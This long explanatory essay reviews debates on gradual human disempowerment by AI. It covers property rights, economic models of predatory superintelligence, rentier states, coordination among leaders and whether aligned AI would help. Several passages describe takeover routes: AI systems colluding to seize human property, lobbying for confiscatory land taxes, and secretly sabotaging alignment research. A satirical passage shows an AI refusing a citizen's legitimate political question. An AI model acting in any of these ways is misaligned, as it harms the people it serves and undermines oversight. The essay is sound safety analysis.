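A ban on its own against AI systems owning property would leave a large gap, because companies can own property and AI systems can run companies. A company that reinvests all its profits and never pays a dividend behaves like the entities in the formula, even though people own its shares. Those shareholders could demand a dividend if they still had enough control, but a foundation has no shareholders. Ohio's rule about managers would close more of the gap than a rule about ownership. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any AI-only company, unless there were strong evidence that its AI systems were deeply aligned.

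Others think AI systems should have property rights to keep people safe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does better by disempowering or destroying it, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could make small, mutually beneficial deals over time, which would give each something to lose from a conflict.

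Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems will want to buy human labour. He adds that companies would have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment if AI systems controlled their own wages, because only an aligned system would choose to repay its training costs.

Letting AI systems own property would give them less reason to revolt, but it could make displacement worse. If they reinvested everything they earned, their wealth could gradually outgrow people's. Taxing that wealth would reduce the risk of displacement, as long as the tax was not so heavy that revolt became attractive again.

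### Would rivalry between AI systems protect people?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) asks how people would fare against AI systems too powerful for any government to punish. His example is a superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. If a government could punish theft, and people lost less by punishing it than by the theft itself, the system would buy the zinc. Thompson then considers three cases without this protection.

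| | Several rival systems | One dominant system | A single encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people can still rely on** | They can move production to a rival's territory | The system wants their future output | They can refuse to produce a surplus |
| **If the system is patient** | It takes a moderate share in every period | It taxes people in every period | It pays in advance for zinc |
| **If it is impatient** | It takes everything once, then people move and lose less | It takes everything in every period | It ignores people, who live at subsistence |

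The system faces the same trade-off in the first two cases. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, and s what it gets in each later period, after people have moved away or have little reason to produce. T is what it gets per period by taking a moderate share. If the system values each period δ times as much as the one before, it chooses the moderate share when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

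which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the system holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be very patient. He therefore warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed, could make powerful ones more predatory.

In the single encounter, the system has no future income to protect, so it would steal any surplus it found. People therefore produce only what they need to live on, which is not worth stealing. To get more zinc, the system has to pay first and wait. It does so if βE ≥ I, where E is the value of the trade, β is the discount factor for waiting, and I is what the system would gain by ignoring people.

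Thompson writes that people are worse off in each successive case because they lose one protection after another. His payoffs partly support this. An impatient system robs people of everything once in the first case and in every period in the second. In the third case, however, people paid in advance do as well as they would from ordinary trade, and even those the system ignores keep what they produce. That looks better than paying taxes to the dominant system forever.

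Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient. If rival systems collude, people effectively cannot leave, because every system takes the same amount.

But his model also assumes that people produce something worth having. He defends this by appealing to comparative advantage, which guarantees very little once machines are cheap. Suppose machines could use the land better than people do, so that the system in the example would get 8 per period after taking everything, instead of 2. Then it would take everything however patient it was, because 10 followed by 8 in every later period is better than 6 in every period. People could not protect their land by threatening to stop work, either, because land, unlike unmined zinc, can be taken whether they work or not.

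His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. He acknowledges that the dominant system might enslave people, but argues that it would feed, treat and educate them if this made them more productive. People would survive, but permanent slavery would be an existential catastrophe.

### Would AI systems respect people's property?

AI systems that lack overwhelming power might find it more profitable to obey the law than to try to take over the world. A system that tried would have to defeat other AI systems as well as people, whereas it could become rich quite safely by selling its work. The weaker people became, the less a system would gain by getting rid of them.

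Assadi adds that taking anyone's property makes everyone else's less secure. Alaska's wealth, apart from federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because Americans elsewhere would then fear for their own property and the economy would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people, even if human labour were worthless. They might also want to protect obsolete owners because they would eventually become obsolete themselves as newer systems arrived.

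The main reply is that AI systems could collude, take what people own and share it out among themselves. Each system would need assurance that it would not be the next victim, and a simple rule such as "AI systems keep their property and people don't" could provide it. Assadi recognises this danger, along with two others: a single system that dominates everyone, and a group of systems that coordinate so well that they no longer need property law.

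He doubts that AI systems will coordinate that well. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal if they cannot verify each other's strength or commit to keeping their promises, and inspecting a neural network does not reliably reveal what it will do. He also thinks a rule that separates AI systems from people would be harder to adopt if both had worked in the same organisations for years. Laws that deny AI systems any rights would make the dividing line clearer.

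The historical evidence for Assadi's argument is mixed. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, but the United States government took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting the government's offers and the wars with them became more costly. But the Cherokees still lost their land, so people could not count on AI systems to avoid the same mistake. He also concedes that taking everything may well have been in the colonists' interest in Tasmania, where they found no authorities to negotiate with.

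If AI systems colluded to seize people's property, that would be a takeover. But with enough influence over legislation, they might get people's land legally. Suppose they backed a land tax so high that only the most productive users could afford it. The tax would apply equally to everyone, and AI systems that could pay it would have little to fear from it. A person whose flat had room for several hundred server racks might have to sell it to pay the tax. Under Assadi's argument, AI systems have a reason to uphold property rights, but not to keep taxes low enough for people to go on owning anything.

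## Could governments and culture stop serving people, and would people let it happen?

A land tax that pushed people off their land would have to pass a legislature, and today voters could remove the politicians who supported it. Property, benefits and the courts all depend on governments, so the displacement argument needs a reason why governments would stop looking after the people they govern. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud proposed one in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, markets and culture have served people largely because they needed people to function. If AI can do what people do, that need disappears, and institutions can drift away from human interests without anyone wanting them to. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a version later in 2025 as *Position: Humanity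 Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and co-authors call a social system aligned when it broadly produces what people want. This is a looser use of the word than for AI systems. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
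2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems run on human work and thought. The effect of that dependence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. The less a system depends on people, the less influence they have over it in either way, and the further its results may drift from what they want.
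4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that has grown rich can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

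The first claim is consistent with wars and pollution. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that the human population has grown, become richer and lived longer despite such harms. Most of the argument rests on the second claim, that dependence on people is a large part of the reason.

### Do institutions look after the people they need?

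In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said that democracy spread more through competition than through moral progress, because schooling and political rights for ordinary people made a country richer and its army stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Kulveit and co-authors similarly argue that even states that seized property and committed genocide still relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

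History supports only a weaker version of this. Slave owners depended entirely on the work of enslaved people and treated them horribly. The Khmer Rouge needed farm labour, yet about a fifth of Cambodia's population died under its rule between 1975 and 1979, and a Vietnamese invasion ended the regime. Being needed by an employer or a ruler protects people mainly when they can withhold their work, by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight, or when they work better free than under coercion. Programmers who can resign have both protections, unlike enslaved cotton pickers, but would lose both if AI could replace them.

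It is less clear that institutions neglect people they do not need. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, many have working children, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves one day. If nobody worked, people's votes would be the only one of these reasons left for governments to support them.

### The economy

Companies would hand over control to AI systems because the systems worked well. In a story from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm's AI trading system beats human traders, so its competitors buy one too. None of them feels disempowered. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the right to overrule the AI, but doing so has become expensive. Problems appear only later, as the systems pursue measures of success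 that don't quite match what is good for people.

People would still own the companies, at least at first, and Duvenaud expects them to do very well for a long time, with nearly every good and service becoming cheaper. People would enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger comes when some basic resource, such as land or power, becomes scarce again. He imagines a family living contentedly on an acre of land, and the government or the rest of the economy starting to treat this as "criminally decadent" because the same acre could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving.

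Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that people could not keep collecting a small rent forever. In his example, the family loses its land because the government and public opinion turn against it, even though it never runs out of money. The economic argument therefore depends on what happens to states and culture.

### States

Governments now get much of their revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and they need people to staff their armies and offices. Kulveit and co-authors expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. AI could also give the state far more influence over what citizens think and do.

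Elections might not help. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, but to have no workable way to keep that promise because of competition with other countries. Frustrated voters would then elect someone else, who would fail in the same way. He notes that when governments consider a matter important enough, they do not offer voters a choice, and that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

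He also expects governments to restrict protest. States can tolerate people blocking roads when most have jobs to go to, but perhaps not when 30 or 40 per cent of the population is free to do it all day. Wiblin saw a tension, since citizens with more free time, and with AI to help them organise, ought to have more political power. Duvenaud agreed, and said this was why governments would crack down. Governments would also no longer need to let people move around freely to get to work.

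The Great Depression is a partial test of how governments treat people whose labor isn't needed. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German workers were unemployed. Germany became a dictatorship, while the United States stayed a democracy and greatly expanded relief for the poor, so mass unemployment does not force a government to repress people. But both countries expected to need their workers again, unlike a fully automated country.

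Duvenaud gives another reason governments might become less liberal. Today, one person can usually get rich without making others poorer. If everyone lived on a basic income from a fixed budget, citizens would compete for the same money, and each would gain by silencing the others' claims. He concedes that this would not apply if people could persuade the government to enlarge the budget.

Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but finds it hard to see how heads of government and company bosses would lose theirs if their AI systems were aligned with them. Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping decisions. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which the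 rest of the state and the citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials would not notice and change the systems' goals.

### What oil states show

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence, and said its discussion of rentier states was one of the few places that offered any. A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources such as oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens.

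In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes weaken the demand for representation and that oil money pays for security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government itself controls the income.

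Institutions that existed before the money also matter. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI arrives, though Norway still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

Some rentier states provide for their people while giving them little say. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provide their citizens with health care, education and often housing. But in Equatorial Guinea, most people remained poor after oil made the country one of Africa's richest per head. The evidence from oil therefore supports the fear that people will lose their political voice more strongly than the fear that they will starve.

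The Gulf states also pose a problem for the idea that governments serve the people they need. Only about one in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates is a citizen. Foreigners do most of the work, but they cannot vote and receive far fewer benefits than citizens, who live well even though the economy depends little on their labour. Nationality and family ties seem to matter more than usefulness. However, citizens hold many of the posts in the government and the security forces, where a revolt would be most dangerous to a ruler.

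Even a state that depends on oil revenue needs some workers. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. A government funded by taxes on AI that used machines to run and guard the data centres would not have to fear such a strike. In that respect, the danger that a government stops serving its people is greater with AI than the history of oil states suggests.

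### Culture

Customs that stopped people from working or raising children have tended to die out along with the groups that adopted them. Davidson praises Kulveit and co-authors for noticing that this check would disappear if machines did the work. A movement that urged people to stop having children and talk only to AI companions could spread through an automated country without making it poorer.

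Davidson doubted that culture would stop serving people, because people would still be the audience. As long as they had most of the money, they would decide what sold. Some would fall for addictive content, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that economists tend to take people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. His example was anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, which he thinks influence Elon Musk's views. Davidson replied that ideas harmful to Musk had generally reduced his influence, so they would not spread in the long run. He added that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. Duvenaud was not reassured, because people already produce clickbait for money and would have AI do the same.

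A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compared AI content with Voltaire's. The court of Louis XVI read him although he attacked its privileges, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. If AI systems became the best writers and argued for giving power to AI, they might persuade people in the same way. But the commenter thought AI would make wit abundant. Even if only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content were on humanity's side, their work might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the side they liked better.

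This is a good reply if people choose what to read with an open mind. It is weaker if the content has already changed what they like, or if the companies that distribute it prefer one side.

### How a loss in one place weakens the others

People could use each of these systems to repair the others. For example, voters could make the government tax AI companies, or a popular movement could get voters to care about the problem. Kulveit and co-authors expect this to get harder because those who profit from replacing people also have an incentive to influence politics and culture.

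| If people lose influence over... | ...this becomes harder |
|---|---|
| **The economy** | Putting pressure on governments through strikes, taxes and donations, and paying for culture they value |
| **The state** | Protecting their property and incomes, and limiting manipulation by media companies |
| **Culture** | Agreeing on what to demand from politicians, and refusing products that harm them |

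How much influence people lose depends heavily on the strength of these links. Suppose automation directly costs people 10 per cent of their influence over each system, and every loss causes a further loss a quarter as large in each of the other two. The total loss in each system then settles at 20 per cent. If the further losses are 40 per cent as large, it settles at 50 per cent. If they are half as large or more, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured these links, so the argument does not establish which case is realistic.

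Davidson asked why three systems that start out serving people would not keep one another doing so. A co-author replied that they could just as easily go wrong together. In the calculation, people start to lose influence only when automation replaces them faster than they can find other ways to exert it. Strong links between the systems then make the loss much worse.

### Drift or collapse?

Kasirzadeh describes a different slow path, in which institutions break down, whereas institutions that drift away from people may still work very well. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and hackers get into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators.

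Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the attack, but in this one the blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious to cooperate, governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

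In a decisive catastrophe, such as the one caused by Bostrom's paperclip maker, a single system reaches every important part of society, and nothing counteracts its growing influence. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a few parts of society, and the damage spreads from part to part.

She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since world output had recovered to above its 2019 level by 2021.

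Chin puts accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment in one category, as unintentional processes involving many agents. This grouping makes sense for classifying causes, but the remedies could conflict. Backup power stations and efficient public services would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely. They would do nothing to stop a state from gradually ceasing to serve its citizens, and a state that automated its services to make them efficient would need people even less.

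### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts portray people as oddly passive. He objects that they include feedback that "exclusively" reinforces the danger. Real societies also produce feedback that counteracts it, such as a backlash that grows as more people lose their jobs. He thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict.

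Jedlička's "exclusively" goes too far. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance leads to more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and co-authors describe voting and consumer choice as forces that correct institutions, but argue that these forces will weaken. Jedlička himself notes that they expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution. He has a stronger case that neither account examines how opposition would organise or when it might succeed.

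Jedlička emphasises that people respond to what they believe is happening. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Predictions about AI could instead frighten people into preventing what was predicted. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity", in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect the technology before the breakthrough arrives.

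Jedlička expects AI to divide people. Those whose livelihoods depend on it could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who have lost their jobs or autonomy. Personal attachments could deepen the divide. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Some people who grow up with such machines may defend them, while others may rebel against machines that tell them what to do, because people often try to win back a freedom they feel is being taken away.

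His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the textile industry went on mechanising. The Swing Riots had a more lasting effect. The government executed 19 rioters and transported hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers gave up a machine that saved them little and put their barns at risk of arson. The choice would have been harder if competitors with machines had been driving them out of business.

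Jedlička sees a rehearsal for something similar in today's hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and strikes by creative workers. He acknowledges that these protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but they could grow, especially since many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. The American film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 were able to win limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed their scripts. Employers would lose nothing from a strike by people they had already replaced with AI.

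Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people can still withhold their work and governments still rely on human soldiers and police. If Duvenaud is right about the good years, that is also when many people would see least reason to resist. The best reason to hope they would act anyway is Jedlička's argument that people can mobilise against a loss they only foresee. A late revolt is also possible. Jedlička imagines a long period of disempowerment before unrest erupts "out of the blue", but warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades.

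He also doubts that AI would displace people everywhere at once. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Kulveit and co-authors would answer that those who resist competitive pressure eventually lose out to those who do not. But a country can grow more slowly than its neighbours for a long time without disappearing. Whether it could hold out indefinitely would depend on whether faster-growing countries could buy or take what its people needed.

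### Could leaders stop it in time?

Popular resistance might not be necessary if leaders acted. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a takeover because people can respond to it as it appears. People may notice a takeover too late, and a powerful opponent will resist any attempt to stop it. A slow decline gives people years to study what is going wrong, with AI to help them, and everyone has more reason to stop it as it gets worse.

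He also thinks that few people would need to agree, perhaps only the leaders of a handful of governments and AI companies. They would face the same choice repeatedly, so each would have something to lose by breaking an agreement. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both hold back on automation, and 1 a year if both race. A country that races secretly while the other holds back gains 5 a year until it is caught, after which both race for ever. If detection takes n years, and a country values each year δ times as much as the one before, it keeps the agreement when

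δⁿ ≥ 1/2

If cheating takes one year to detect, even a country that values each year half as much as the one before will comply. If it takes ten years, a country will cheat if it discounts the future by more than about 7 per cent a year. If a ten-year lead were enough to dominate the other country for good, the threat to race afterwards would not deter cheating.

Davidson lists several ways cooperation could fail. Countries may be unable to check on each other. To verify that a country's AI will keep a promise, an inspector would have to examine its training data and code, but the country would fear that the inspector might pass on its secrets. If the inspector is an AI, someone must verify it first. There may also be hundreds of officials, owners and senior researchers who matter, some of whom hate one another too much to accept a deal that would benefit both sides. They might also adopt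 ideologies that deny anything is being lost. Davidson finds such a failure easier to imagine when people stand to lose the distant future than when they stand to lose their lives.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that rivals who agree that cooperation would benefit them may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose a treaty to slow automation is worth 10 to two countries together. The leading country demands 8 because it is giving up a bigger advantage, while the other insists on 5. Either would accept a poor share rather than have no treaty, but each hopes the other will give way first. The naval powers solved a similar problem in 1922, when they limited the battleships of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. The agreement held for more than a decade, until Japan, which resented its share, pulled out. An agreement to prevent displacement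 might need to last much longer.

The same co-author also argued that leaders might knowingly give up long-run control for short-run power. A leader might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years, even if an AI then takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts this trade puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse may lose their position much sooner.

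How tempting the deal is depends on how far away the loss is. Suppose it multiplies a leader's power by g for T years and then leaves nothing, while refusing means keeping the same power for ever. A leader who discounts each year by the factor δ accepts if

g × (1 − δᵀ) > 1

If the deal doubles the leader's power for 100 years before the loss, any leader who discounts the future by more than 0.7 per cent a year should take it. If it adds only 10 per cent, the threshold is about 2.4 per cent a year, and a leader with that discount rate is still quite patient. But if the loss comes after 20 years instead of 100, a leader would have to discount the future by about 11 per cent a year to accept the same 10 per cent gain.

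Leaders may therefore ignore a distant loss but take an approaching one seriously, which partly supports Davidson. By then, though, they may have handed over too much to reverse course. Davidson expects technology to give people very long lives, which would make them more careful about the next century. He also objected that a leader with an aligned AI would not have to lose anything, because the AI would keep representing the leader's interests. The co-author expected that such AI would perform worse, so competition would discourage leaders from using it.

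### How kings lost their power

European kings also had armies, advisers and strong reasons to keep their power. Kulveit gave the British crown as an example, and a commenter disagreed with him about whether kings lost power gradually or by force. The main events in Britain support parts of both accounts.

| Date | What happened | Part played by force |
|---|---|---|
| **1649** | Parliament's side executes Charles I after winning a civil war | Decisive |
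| **1660** | Charles II regains the throne and accepts new restrictions | Memory of the war |
| **1688–89** | James II flees an invading army, and his successors accept that they cannot raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent | Decisive |
| **1708** | Queen Anne refuses to approve a bill, the last time a monarch does so | None |
| **1760** | George III gives up the income from most crown lands in return for a fixed yearly payment | None |
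| **1834–35** | William IV replaces the government, but the new one loses an election and falls within months | None |

Force settled who controlled taxes and the army. Over the next century and a half, the crown lost its remaining powers peacefully, and nobody formally abolished the royal veto. The commenter argued that even this was not really peaceful, because kings had seen America break away and revolutionaries behead Louis XVI. On that view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the others.

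The commenter is right that the crown's history is poor evidence for a loss of power that involves no seizure. The kings faced rivals who wanted to rule and raised armies to do it, whereas in displacement by competition no AI system seeks to rule as Parliament did. But the later stages of the crown's decline show how little a ruler can do after losing control of money and soldiers. William IV still had the right to appoint a government, but he lacked the majority in Parliament needed to keep it in office.

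Another commenter suggested that kings lost power because they stopped being useful. Medieval lords needed a king to settle their disputes without war, and removed kings who served them badly. When monarchs later gained something close to the absolute power they had always claimed, the lords no longer had that reason to support them. This explanation is the closest to Kulveit's theory of institutions, but the process it describes would be slow at best, since the French monarchy survived for more than a century after Louis XIV took personal control of the government in 1661.

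British monarchs also kept their palaces after they lost their power. Parliament could be generous because keeping one family in luxury cost the country very little. Supporting eight billion people, even modestly, would take much more land and energy.

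## Would aligned AI prevent displacement, and what else might?

Davidson doubts that everyone could lose control, mainly because a leader with an aligned AI system would have an adviser that served the leader's aims and could see trouble coming. European kings, by contrast, relied on advisers who had interests of their own and often misjudged events. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. He considers a scenario where everyone loses control even after alignment succeeds to be coherent, but guesses that it is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

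If Davidson is right, displacement needs few remedies of its own, because alignment research and safeguards against power grabs would deal with most of it.

### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit replies that companies, government departments and other organisations, rather than individual people, develop and deploy most AI, so it will serve those organisations. He thinks organisations are much less aligned with people than they appear, and that some could keep their power for longer than people do. He also doubts that present-day AI is aligned with individual people at all, or that anyone is seriously trying to make it so.

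Whether aligned AI would prevent displacement therefore depends largely on who its principal is. Suppose a government uses an AI system to plan its budget, and the system finds that the state would collect more tax if automated companies took over farmland that now feeds ten million people.

If the system is aligned with the president, it explains the consequences and does what the president decides. The farmland is safe if the president cares about the people it feeds. But this creates a danger of power concentration, because the system would also help if the president asked how to cancel the next election.

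If the system is aligned with the treasury, it recommends the sale because the treasury's job is to raise revenue, even though nobody in the government wants people to go hungry. A minister can refuse, but must then find the money elsewhere, and the next minister may approve the sale.

If the system is aligned with the citizens, it presumably rejects the sale or insists on feeding the ten million some other way. But citizens want different things, and somebody has to decide how much weight each of them gets. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines officials fighting over the written principles of a government's AI, some wanting it to care about world peace and others about the national interest. In this scenario, the AI ends up with muddled instructions that favour the growth of one part of the state and permanently marginalise everyone else.

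Davidson's claim fits the president's system well, so the disagreement is about the treasury's. A sceptic who debated this with Kulveit conceded that aligning every AI system with something like the mission of a non-profit would lead to trouble, but did not expect the people who run institutions to allow it. Shareholders, board members and ministers would vote against a change if they learned that it would make them lose power. Self-interest would be enough to make them do this, even if they didn't cooperate. In the sceptic's view, AI could make all the decisions as long as people still chose how to spend the profits.

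This answer is good if the minister can rewrite the system's instructions, but less convincing if no single person can. A large company may have thousands of shareholders, and a treasury's duties are often set out in laws that only a majority can amend. An AI system could then keep serving a purpose that few of the people in charge would choose today.

### Would AI warn people, and could they act on it?

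The same sceptic expected people to ask their AI systems where a given form of government would lead. If the answer was that humanity would lose all control, the sceptic said, "we'll do something else". Kulveit asked who "we" referred to. He imagined a citizen asking a helpful, harmless and honest AI, which politely confirms that the country is on course for gradual disempowerment and needs a massive reform of government. The AI says it cannot advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, and offers some mental health advice instead.

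The joke makes a serious point. Developers make AI safer partly by training it to obey the law and to refuse to help with political upheaval, and this training could hinder people who need large political changes. They could still campaign and vote, though, and a prime minister who asked the same question would probably get a more useful answer.

Others worried about speed. A defender of the paper argued that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people think will not survive. But under the sceptic's proposal, AI could run the organisation from day to day, and people could still occasionally ask it where things were heading. Asking would cause little delay, though acting on the answer may put the organisation at a serious competitive disadvantage.

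People may also prefer not to hear it. One commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI system that satisfies people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, an assistant aligned with them will leave it alone. Another commenter replied that the people who did listen would keep their influence, so if only 1 per cent listened, humanity might keep a hundredth of its potential influence over the future rather than losing all of it.

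That works for problems people can solve separately, such as investing their own savings, but not for a race between rivals. If half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and honest answers about the long-term future might embarrass the companies that sell it. Developers could then stop offering AI that is honest on those subjects, and might deceive themselves so thoroughly that even their owners had no access to an honest version. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't think the threat was large. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, which may make it truthful about other things, and a developer's employees would have strong reasons to want honest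 AI for themselves.

Davidson also argues that partial alignment may not last long. Society would set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these AIs were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be a takeover. They might also neither sabotage the work nor care whether it succeeds, but Davidson thinks people would probably notice that.

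A commenter who tried to summarise Kulveit's outlook described a slower process, in which people stay involved for decades and some alignment failures appear only after a long time. AI might also become excellent at whatever sells while remaining poor at messy problems such as preventing displacement. Davidson's argument is strongest if AI becomes good at everything at about the same time. AI can already solve famous maths problems, but a proof is much easier to check than advice about how a society will look in fifty years.

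### Could aligned systems build cooperation themselves?

Critch and Christiano had a version of this argument in 2021, in the comments on Critch's Production Web story. Christiano asked why companies run by AI would stop benefiting their shareholders if the AI was aligned with those shareholders. An aligned company, he argued, would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

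Critch answered by describing how the owners lose touch with the company. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to stop holding them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. The board members tell it to go ahead anyway because their competitors are doing the same, although they all wish everyone would slow down.

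Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment. Alignment research tries to prevent systems that keep their owners happy from day to day while drifting ever further from what they want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. This arithmetic describes a drift only if every small error adds to the last and nobody corrects any of them.

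One commenter suspected that the two disagreed about how hard the checks would be. If a small team could check a system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition stops the board from checking it. If a check takes nearly as much human effort as training the system did, the main problem is alignment.

The two also disagreed about whether aligned AI could be left to solve the problem of cooperation. Vanessa Kosoy thought it plausible, because people could ask aligned but uncooperative systems to design cooperative ones, and the systems would have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought others might do the same. Shulman added that leaders whose AI did not blatantly lie to them would learn that extinction was approaching, and that a handful of governments could force a slowdown.

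Critch does not want to rely on this. He thinks giving everyone an AI system that serves them well would amplify everyone's influence at once, and may only bring a bad outcome sooner. He wants developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, meaning that other people can see what a system is doing and that it is fair and beneficial. Otherwise, he expects disputes over what each system is doing and more pressure on everyone to compete. Google DeepMind's *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) supports him on one point. Developers usually train AI as if the rest of the world would stay the same, but deploying it changes how others behave, so a system may excel at its training tasks and still interact badly with other systems.

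One commenter described how aligned AI systems could fail to cooperate in a war. In this scenario, two governments delegate military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but worse at bargaining than the governments believe. The systems honestly recommend automatic threats as the best strategy. Something sets the threats off, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast this danger. The commenter was less sure that leaders would notice a weakness in systems that were better than people at so much else.

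The war story supports Critch's claim that loyalty is not enough, but it involves incompetence and sudden destruction. Kosoy and Shulman have the better argument about displacement over many years, because there would be time to notice that the systems bargained badly. Their argument still depends on each government accepting a deal that its AI finds.

### What does it cost to keep people in charge?

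Christiano thought competition was too weak to matter much if alignment required little sacrifice. In his example, the average investor saves 99 per cent of income, while someone who wants to enjoy life saves 95 per cent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, the fall is closer to a third.

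The example assumes that people save nearly everything they earn. Someone who saved half of their income would keep only about a hundredth of their original share. They would still be about 100 times richer than before, but could be priced out of land.

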